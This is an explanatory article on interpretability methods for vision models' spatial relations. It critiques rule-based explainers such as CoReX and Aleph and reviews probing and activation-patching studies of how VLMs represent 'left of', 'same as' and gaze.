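The clearest example of a rule that can't mean what it seems to comes from the tissue network. One of its rules is "cancerous, if concept 1097 is bottom right of concept 247", which covered 213 of the 250 cancerous training pictures. This is strange because a slice of tissue has no natural top or right. The network is also a ResNet-50, which averages each channel over all positions just before the final classification step, so where a channel is active in the last grid makes almost no difference to the answer. (VGG16, the network for the other datasets, passes the whole grid on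 and can compare positions.) Earlier layers of a ResNet-50 may respond to how things are arranged, but the output can't depend on whether one of these final channels is active to the bottom right of another. The rules for the tissue network still had a fidelity of 1.000 on training pictures.

A rule about position can predict the output of a network that has discarded positions, perhaps because the rule also checks that both concepts are present. CoReX records a relation only if both were relevant in the image. A compass relation holds as soon as part of one region lies in the correct sector as seen from the other, so if concept 1097 covers much of the slide, it will be partly to the bottom right of nearly anything. In that case, "bottom right of" may indicate only that both concepts are present.

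High fidelity is also partly built in, because Aleph keeps adding rules until it has covered every positive example, and it individually lists any example that fits no general rule. The fidelity scores seem to come from the same few hundred pictures that Aleph learned from, and the test pictures have their own separately learned rules. Learning the rules from one set and measuring their fidelity on the other would be more convincing.

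Very different rules can fit equally well. Finzel and colleagues repeated their experiments with Popper, another program for inductive logic programming, in two settings. For the training photographs of women and men, with "woman" as the class to explain, the results were:

| Program | Concepts in the rules | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Popper, first setting | 2 | 0.9975 |
| Aleph | 10 | 1.0000 |
| Popper, second setting | 286 | 0.9975 |

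A reader given only the first explanation would think that the network relies on two concepts, while a reader given only the last would think that it relies on 286. Fidelity gives no reason to prefer either explanation. (Fidelity was more informative for the Picasso faces, where Popper's rules reached only 0.87 on the training pictures and Aleph's reached 0.99.) Similarly, when the researchers found a rule that relied on an artefact at the border of a photograph and forbade that concept, Aleph found new rules that covered everything except that one photograph. They present this as a way for users to correct an explanation. It makes the explanation more sensible, but it doesn't change the network, which still relies on the border if it did before.

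### Four bird experts

Finzel and colleagues asked four people with experience in birding or ornithology to judge explanations for a network that classified similar species of sparrows and blackbirds. The participants ranked 64 items, half for sparrows and half for blackbirds, in groups of four by how useful they were for telling the species apart. Each group contained a saliency map, a rule in words, CoReX's combination of the two, and the official description of the species. The participants preferred the combination and the official description to the map or the rule alone.

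The experts agreed moderately on sparrows (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) and poorly on blackbirds (0.18). With only four people, the results are weak evidence even about preferences.

The official descriptions did well although they contain nothing about how the network works, so the experts must have been judging how well each text or picture described the birds, as the researchers had asked. Their judgments are therefore not evidence about the network. The researchers had also mirrored and rotated the training photographs, so the network may have learned to treat left and right alike. A rule containing "left of" could then seem like a good description to a birder but be irrelevant to the network.

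### Only the relations on the list

A rule can only contain relations that someone has defined in advance. LIME-Aleph has six relations and CoReX has a longer list, but neither can express the difference between two triangles set at different angles, because both lists cover the positions of regions but not their orientations. If a network relied on that angle, the program would return the best rule it could build from relations such as "left of" and "above", and a reader could not tell from the rule that the angle was missing.

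The positions of parts can sometimes express a direction. For a dog in profile, "the muzzle is left of the ears" means "the head faces left", and CoReX could express this if the network had separate channels for muzzles and ears. "The dog looks at the ball" would need a new relation, defined by whether the ball lies on the dog's line of sight. That relation isn't hard to write, but someone has to suspect that it matters first, as with TCAV.

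### Newer explainers with rules and graphs

Several methods from 2025 and 2026 offer rules or relations between concepts, but most of these relations are not spatial ones such as "left of". *Graph Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) links concepts in a graph, where each link is a learned number for how strongly two concepts are related. A strong link between "cup" and "bottle" wouldn't show which is on the left. *Beyond Heatmaps* (2026) also reasons over a graph of concepts, but it shows the user only the top three concepts, with boxes, importance scores and example patches. For an ambulance, these were the chevron markings, the side window with its signs, and the lower part of the vehicle. The viewer has to work out how they are arranged. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (2025) mentions models that reason over scene graphs, which list the objects in a picture and the relations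 between them. These models do name relations, but they have to be built to use scene graphs from the start, so the approach can't explain an ordinary classifier.

Methods that produce logic rules often represent only whether something is present or absent. VisionLogic, by Geng and colleagues, turns units of a network into true-or-false statements and links a statement to an image region if removing that region makes the statement false. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes NeSyViT, which replaces the last layer of a vision transformer with a small set of on-or-off concepts and learns rules over them.

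Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, look for the smallest sets of concepts that are enough to keep an answer, and the smallest sets whose removal changes it. This handles joint effects well, but they find the sets by erasing concepts from the activations, which is again masking. The presence model and the order model therefore get the same explanation, in which the smallest sufficient set is green and blue together and removing either colour changes the answer.

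*Visual Perceptual to Conceptual First-Order Rule Learning Networks* (2026) may come closest to a general solution. Its method learns rules about several objects at once from images, without object labels. The method did well on artificial pictures of simple shapes, and the paper lists rules with spatial information as future work.

### Testing a rule on rearranged pictures

CoReX finds candidate parts in photographs and suggests a relation between them, while LIME-Aleph checks relations by changing them and running the network again. Combining the two methods is possible and would address the main weakness of fidelity, which is that it compares the rules with the network only on pictures where nothing has been moved.

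In an invented example, CoReX's rules agree with a network on 99 of 100 photographs of right-pointing teapots, and the only rule that covers these photographs is "spout right of handle". Mirroring the photographs makes that rule false in all of them, so the rules predict "not a teapot" every time. If the network still answers "teapot" for 95, fidelity on the mirrored photographs is 5%, and the rule described the photographs rather than the network. If the network's answer changes for most of them, the relation is a plausible explanation of its answers. The next step is then to move only the spout, because mirroring also changes where everything is in the frame.

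## Tracing the relation inside the model

Moving the spout may change a network's answer, but this doesn't show where the network represents the relation. Finding out requires access to the activations, which is possible only for models whose weights are public. Researchers use probes to test whether they can read a property from the activations, and activation patching to test whether those activations cause the answer.

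### Probes and activation patching

A vision transformer keeps a list of numbers for each image patch and updates it at every layer. Write h for that list at one layer. A linear probe is the formula

ŷ = Wh + b

where ŷ contains one score per label, such as "left", "middle" and "right". Researchers fit W and b on labelled examples. If the highest score is usually correct on new pictures, the property can be read from h.

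*How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) uses linear probes because a more powerful probe could itself work out the property from cruder information. In its preliminary tests, non-linear probes were more accurate but led to the same conclusions. Even a linear probe shows only that the information is there, not that the model uses it. The network that scored dogs by L + R, for example, contained information about the head's direction but did not use it.

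Activation patching, which has nothing to do with image patches, tests for an effect. A researcher runs the model on two inputs, x and x′, that have different answers. The researcher then repeats the run on x, but replaces the activations at one place with those from the run on x′:

new output = f(x, with h(x) replaced by h(x′))

If the output changes to the one that x′ calls for, the copied activations carry something that determines the answer.

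The two inputs should differ only in the relation, or the copied activations will carry other differences with them. A null result can mislead, because the model may hold the same information elsewhere. Activations copied from another input can also disrupt the model. If there are only two possible answers, a disrupted model will often switch to the other one, as if it had received the opposite relation.

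### Order first, colour afterwards

In *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models*, Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026) traced the relations "left of", "right of", "above" and "below" in five open VLMs: Qwen2-VL-7B, Qwen2-VL-2B, Qwen3-VL-8B, Gemma-3-4B and Pixtral-12B. Their simplest pictures contain three coloured squares in a row or column, and the model must name the colour of the square on a given side of the middle one. Other sets use coloured shapes, pictures of objects, and WhatsUp photographs joined into images of three objects. On the artificial pictures, four of the models answered at least 96% of the questions correctly, and Pixtral answered 55% to 63% correctly.

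The first experiment copied activations at the last position of the prompt, just before the answer. Suppose the original picture shows red, green and blue squares, and the question asks what is left of green. The answer is red. The second picture has other colours and the question asks about the right-hand side, where the answer is black. The new answer then depends on what the copied activations carry:

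| The copied activations carry | New answer |
|---|---|
| nothing that decides the answer | red |
| "the third square" | blue |
| "black" | black |

In Qwen2-VL-7B, copying at layers 0 to 19 left the answer as red. Copying at layers 20 to 22 changed it to blue, and copying from layer 23 onward changed it to black. Blue is not the right answer to either original question, so disruption alone is an unlikely explanation. The model therefore first identifies the square in question by its place in the row, then retrieves its colour. The other models went through the same stages, each at its own layers.

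"Third" could still mean either third in the row or on the right of the picture, because the squares were always in the same places.

### Strips of background

To find where the order comes from, Cui, Prakash and colleagues trained probes on the image embeddings, the activations that the vision encoder passes to the language model. The probes were trained on 90 pictures to classify the squares' own patches as "left", "middle" or "right", and were almost perfect on 30 new ones. When the researchers applied the probes to the background, the labels formed vertical strips, with blank patches above and below the left square also labelled "left". The researchers take this as a sign that background patches encode the order of nearby objects.

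The strips alone are weak evidence for that. In Gemma, they already exist before the encoder's first layer, once the encoder has added a code for grid position to every patch. At that point, the probe gave the matching label an average probability of 0.90 on background patches in a square's column and 0.20 elsewhere. The patches haven't yet exchanged information, so a background patch can't contain information about a square, and the probe is detecting the patch's own column. In Qwen2-VL-7B, which introduces position through attention, the strips form over the first five to ten layers.

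To separate order from location, the researchers also shifted the row of squares left in some pictures and right in others, so the same spot held the third square in one layout and the first in the other. A probe using only location could get at most five of the six squares right, or 83%. For Gemma, accuracy was 81% at the first layer and 99% at layer 10, so by then the encoder has computed something about order. Location remains prominent, though. Probes trained on one layout and tested on the other were right at most 10% of the time in Gemma and 60% in Qwen2-VL-7B. These probes used the squares' patches, so the result doesn't show whether the background holds order or only location.

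### Swapping squares and swapping strips

The next experiment tested whether the model uses this position information. One picture had a red square on the left and a blue square on the right, and a second had the colours reversed. The researchers replaced each square's activations in the first picture with those of the same-coloured square in the second. Each location kept its colour, but its activations now carried the position information of the opposite side. If the model uses this information, it should answer "blue" where it had answered "red".

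In Qwen2-VL-7B, swapping whole strips (the squares and the background above and below them) switched the answer at every stage from the image embeddings to about layer 23. Swapping only the squares' patches did not reliably switch it at any layer. The researchers averaged the results over 100 pairs of pictures and found the same pattern with photographs as backgrounds.

In Qwen2-VL-7B's grid of 12 × 12 patches, each square covers 2 × 2 patches and each full-height strip is four columns wide. The strip swap therefore covers 96 of the 144 patches, while the square swap covers 8. The experiment shows that the squares' patches alone don't determine the answer, but it doesn't show that the background alone would, because neither version swaps the background without the squares.

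Song, Paperno and Gatt (2026), in *Who Is Left of Whom?*, ran a similar test on LLaVA-1.6, InternVL3.5-8B and Pixtral, copying in activations from a picture with the two objects swapped. Averaged over layers, replacing all the image patches changed the answer in 51% to 69% of cases, while replacing only the objects and their strips changed it in 5% to 34%. Replacing all the patches before the first layer of the language model is equivalent to showing it the other picture, so the answer is guaranteed to change. But the weak effect of replacing the objects and strips suggests that the evidence extends beyond them, or that the remaining patches are enough to contradict them.

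The language model can also work out the order itself. Cui, Prakash and colleagues removed the encoder's order information by replacing each square's activations with those of a lone square in the middle of a picture, and the background's activations with those of an empty picture. Accuracy on the squares fell from 100% to 60% in Qwen2-VL-7B and from 98% to 57% in Gemma, while guessing gives 33%. Swapping only the squares' patches now switched Qwen2-VL-7B's answer in layers 11 to 20, so the language model had evidently built a second, more local record of the order. Pixtral seems to rely on this route even when the encoder's information is intact, since swapping strips worked only in its layers 8 to 17.

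### Correcting errors on photographs

If the probes have found something that models use, strengthening it might correct mistakes. The researchers added the probes' directions to every image patch while the models answered questions about photographs from COCO:

new activations of a patch = old activations + α × probe direction

This corrected up to 55% of errors with the best value of α for each photograph, but choosing that value requires knowing the right answer.

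| | Gemma-3-4B | Qwen2-VL-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors corrected, best α for each photograph | 40% | 55% |
| Errors corrected, random directions instead | 10% | 13% |
| Errors corrected, one α for all photographs | 27% | 43% |
| Accuracy before | 53% | 60% |
| Accuracy after, α = 6, all questions asked again | 54% | 71% |

The last row matters because the intervention also spoils some correct answers. Gemma gained almost nothing overall, and Qwen2-VL-2B gained 11 percentage points.

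It is also unclear why the method works. Adding the same vector p to every patch leaves the difference between a cup's activations a and a bottle's activations b unchanged:

(a + αp) − (b + αp) = a − b

The shift therefore doesn't specify which object is on the left, and any gain has to come from how later layers process the shift. The comparison with random directions is good evidence that the probes' directions matter for spatial answers, but much weaker evidence that background patches carry the relation in photographs.

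### Can a map that marks the background be right?

If the signal for "left of" is spread over background patches, a saliency map that marks only the cup and the bottle can miss part of that signal. A map that marks the empty table below the cup may look wrong but be correct. CREG's finding that maps show direction weakly would then be less surprising, since its compass rates a map higher when the scores lie towards the target object.

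A patch's activations can contain information that isn't in its pixels. In the pictures of squares, the background is plain white, so covering part of it with more white doesn't change the image. The activations there may still help determine the answer, because the encoder has added a position code and information from other patches. Similarly, "Elsewhere" units are active on grass because a rabbit is present.

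Which map is correct therefore depends on what the method scores. Occlusion and Integrated Gradients score the input, so a map that marks only the two objects can be correct. Attention maps and gradient methods that start from a late layer score activations, which software then overlays on the picture. These maps can also be correct when they mark the table, but a reader would be wrong to conclude that the model relied on the table's appearance.

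*Where To Look?* (2026) suggests that the mismatch is common. It compared how much each image patch's activations contributed to the output with how much the patch overlapped the region in question. The correlation was weak at every layer of CLIP's image encoder and in six larger VLMs. The paper calls the evidence on the larger models preliminary.

### Mirroring the position code

Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?*, a separate group, edited the position code directly. They kept every pixel in place and gave each patch the code of the mirrored column,

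w′ = W − 1 − w

where w is the patch's column, counted from 0, and W is the number of columns. They then compared the model's answer with its answer to a picture that they had really flipped. On 383 left-right questions, the two answers agreed as follows:

| | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen3-VL-4B | InternVL3-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 8.6% | 6.3% | 19.8% |
| Column codes mirrored | 93.2% | 89.6% | 84.3% |

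As the researchers point out, much of this follows from the encoder's design. Apart from the position code, the encoder treats a patch nearly the same way wherever it is, so mirroring the codes has nearly the same effect as moving the patches.

The language model gives the image patches its own position numbers, but mirroring those numbers or reversing the order of the columns changed at most about 3% of left-right answers. Mirroring is a weak test in Qwen2.5-VL because it barely alters the calculation there. By contrast, removing the encoder's column code reduced accuracy to between 48% and 50%, about the 50% expected from guessing.

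This loss is larger than in the pictures of squares, where models stayed well above chance without the encoder's order information. The models and pictures differ, so the results don't contradict each other. Two of the models still answered consistently on a few photographs, and reversing both the language model's position numbers and its patch order changed about 30% of those answers, so the language model's order information may be a weak backup.

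Disruption is a bigger problem here because the questions have two options. To measure it, the researchers shuffled the columns at random. Shuffles that preserved the order of the two objects still changed 17% to 44% of answers, and shuffles that reversed it changed 19 to 31 percentage points more. The answers therefore tend to follow the objects' order in the position code. They might also follow the half of the picture where the target object lands, as in the screen-half strategy. The experiment could not separate this from order.

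In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 28 of the encoder's 32 blocks let patches exchange information only within small windows. Mirroring the codes in all 28 changed 6.7% of the answers that had been correct for both the original and the flipped picture. Mirroring them in the other four blocks, where patches exchange information across the whole picture, changed 95.4%, the same as mirroring them in all 32. Mirroring them in the last block alone changed 72.5%.

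### How a small model learns left and right

None of these experiments explains how attention can turn a position code into "left" or "right". *Left-Right Symmetry Breaking in CLIP-style Vision-Language Models* (Yamamoto, Noguchi and Tanizawa, 2026) studies this in models small enough to analyze part by part. Each picture is a row of ten cells with one or two objects, and a caption might read "17 is on the left of 19", where the numbers stand for kinds of object. As in CLIP, training makes the encodings of a picture and its caption similar. The models learned the relation well enough to apply it to pairs of objects that had never appeared together in training. Training on more kinds of object improved this ability much more than training on more arrangements.

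The researchers then reduced the image encoder to one layer with four attention heads. How strongly a head attends to an object depends mainly on two terms, one for the kind of object and one for its cell. In one head the second term rises steadily from left to right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that object 17 gets 1 point, object 19 gets 2, and each step to the right adds ½:

| Left object | Right object | Score of left object | Score of right object |
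|---|---|---|---|
| 17 in cell 2 | 19 in cell 8 | 2 | 6 |
| 19 in cell 2 | 17 in cell 8 | 3 | 5 |
| 19 in cell 2 | 17 in cell 3 | 3 | 2½ |

In the first two rows, the head attends more to the right-hand object, whichever object it is. In the third row, the objects are too close together, and the head's attention depends on the kind of object instead. Other heads attend more to the left-hand object, so the encoder's output can include which object is on which side. When the researchers removed the position term, the model still recognised the objects, but its accuracy on their order fell to about 50%.

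An attention map of this head would show direction in a sense, since the right-hand object would usually be brighter. But a reader who didn't know what the head does would probably conclude that this object mattered more.

Yamamoto and colleagues found the same slope in small two-dimensional pictures and in rows of three objects. It is unknown whether large models trained on photographs use this slope, but it gives a reason why editing position codes could reverse an answer.

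### Same or different

"Same as" is a useful comparison because it doesn't depend on where the objects are. Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Doors of Perception*, trained vision transformers to judge whether two objects had the same shape and colour. Models that started from CLIP or DINOv2 were at least 97% accurate. In the CLIP model, patches of an object attended mostly to the same object in the early layers, and attention between the two objects peaked around layer 6. A model trained from scratch didn't develop these two stages and reached only 76.5% accuracy.

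In a harder task, each picture contained two pairs of objects, and the model had to decide whether both pairs showed the same relation. This required it to judge each pair and then compare the judgements. A linear probe could read the model's judgement of each pair almost perfectly from layer 5 onwards. To try to change that judgement, the researchers added the probe's direction for "different" to the activations of a matching pair. At layer 5, this made the model behave as if the pair didn't match. In later layers the same edit mostly failed, even though the probe was just as accurate there.

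This is the clearest case in these studies of a probe still reading a relation from activations where the model no longer uses it. The relation may be left over from earlier processing. From layer 6 on, the objects' patches directed nearly all their outgoing attention to background patches, and Lepori and colleagues suggest that processing may have moved to those patches.

### Positions more than relations

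The studies of left and right found that the answer comes mainly from the vision encoder's position code in most of the models tested. The studies of squares and of "same" both found that an object's own patches can stop being the ones that matter. For "same", the only evidence that the background takes over is a pattern of attention.

Researchers have traced the position of each object better than the relation between objects. To represent "the cup is left of the bottle", a model must also represent which object is the target. Song and colleagues found a direction for this role in the activations at the question's words, and pushing against it weakened the models' preference for the correct answer. In their models the picture comes before the question, so the image patches have identical activations whether the question asks about the cup or the bottle. Those patches therefore can't encode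 which object is the target, however well a map scores them.

Many errors seem to arise at that later step. When Cui, Yang and colleagues swapped the two objects in questions that models got wrong, 64% to 93% of the answers stayed the same, even though the correct answer had reversed.

### Has anyone traced gaze direction?

Nobody appears to have used activation patching to trace the gaze direction of a person or animal in a picture. The title of *Gaze Heads* (2026) refers to attention heads that control which part of an image a VLM describes, not to the gaze of a person or animal in the image.

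The closest thing to a probe is *Gaze-LLE* (2024), which trains a decoder on the unchanged activations of DINOv2 to locate what a person is looking at. The decoder has several transformer layers, so it may compute much of the relation itself instead of reading it from DINOv2. It could also locate gaze targets well by using head direction, which Zhang and colleagues found VLMs mostly rely on.

Related work studies orientation. *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients* (2025) rotates toy figures and a virtual frog and examines how CLIP's encodings change. *Beyond the Training Cameras* (2026) uses probes to look for the direction from which a camera views a scene. Neither paper separates the direction of an animal's eyes from the direction of its head.

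The photographs in which only the actor's eyes move would suit activation patching well. An experimenter could run the model on one photograph where the actor looks at a cup and another where he or she looks at a bottle, then copy the activations of the eye patches from the bottle run into the cup run. If the answer changes from "cup" to "bottle", those activations carry information about gaze. Repeating this with the whole head, and then with the background, would show whether the information has spread to those patches. The model must first answer both photographs correctly, and with four objects, guessing would achieve this once in 16 attempts on average. The first task is therefore to find an open model that reliably uses the eyes.
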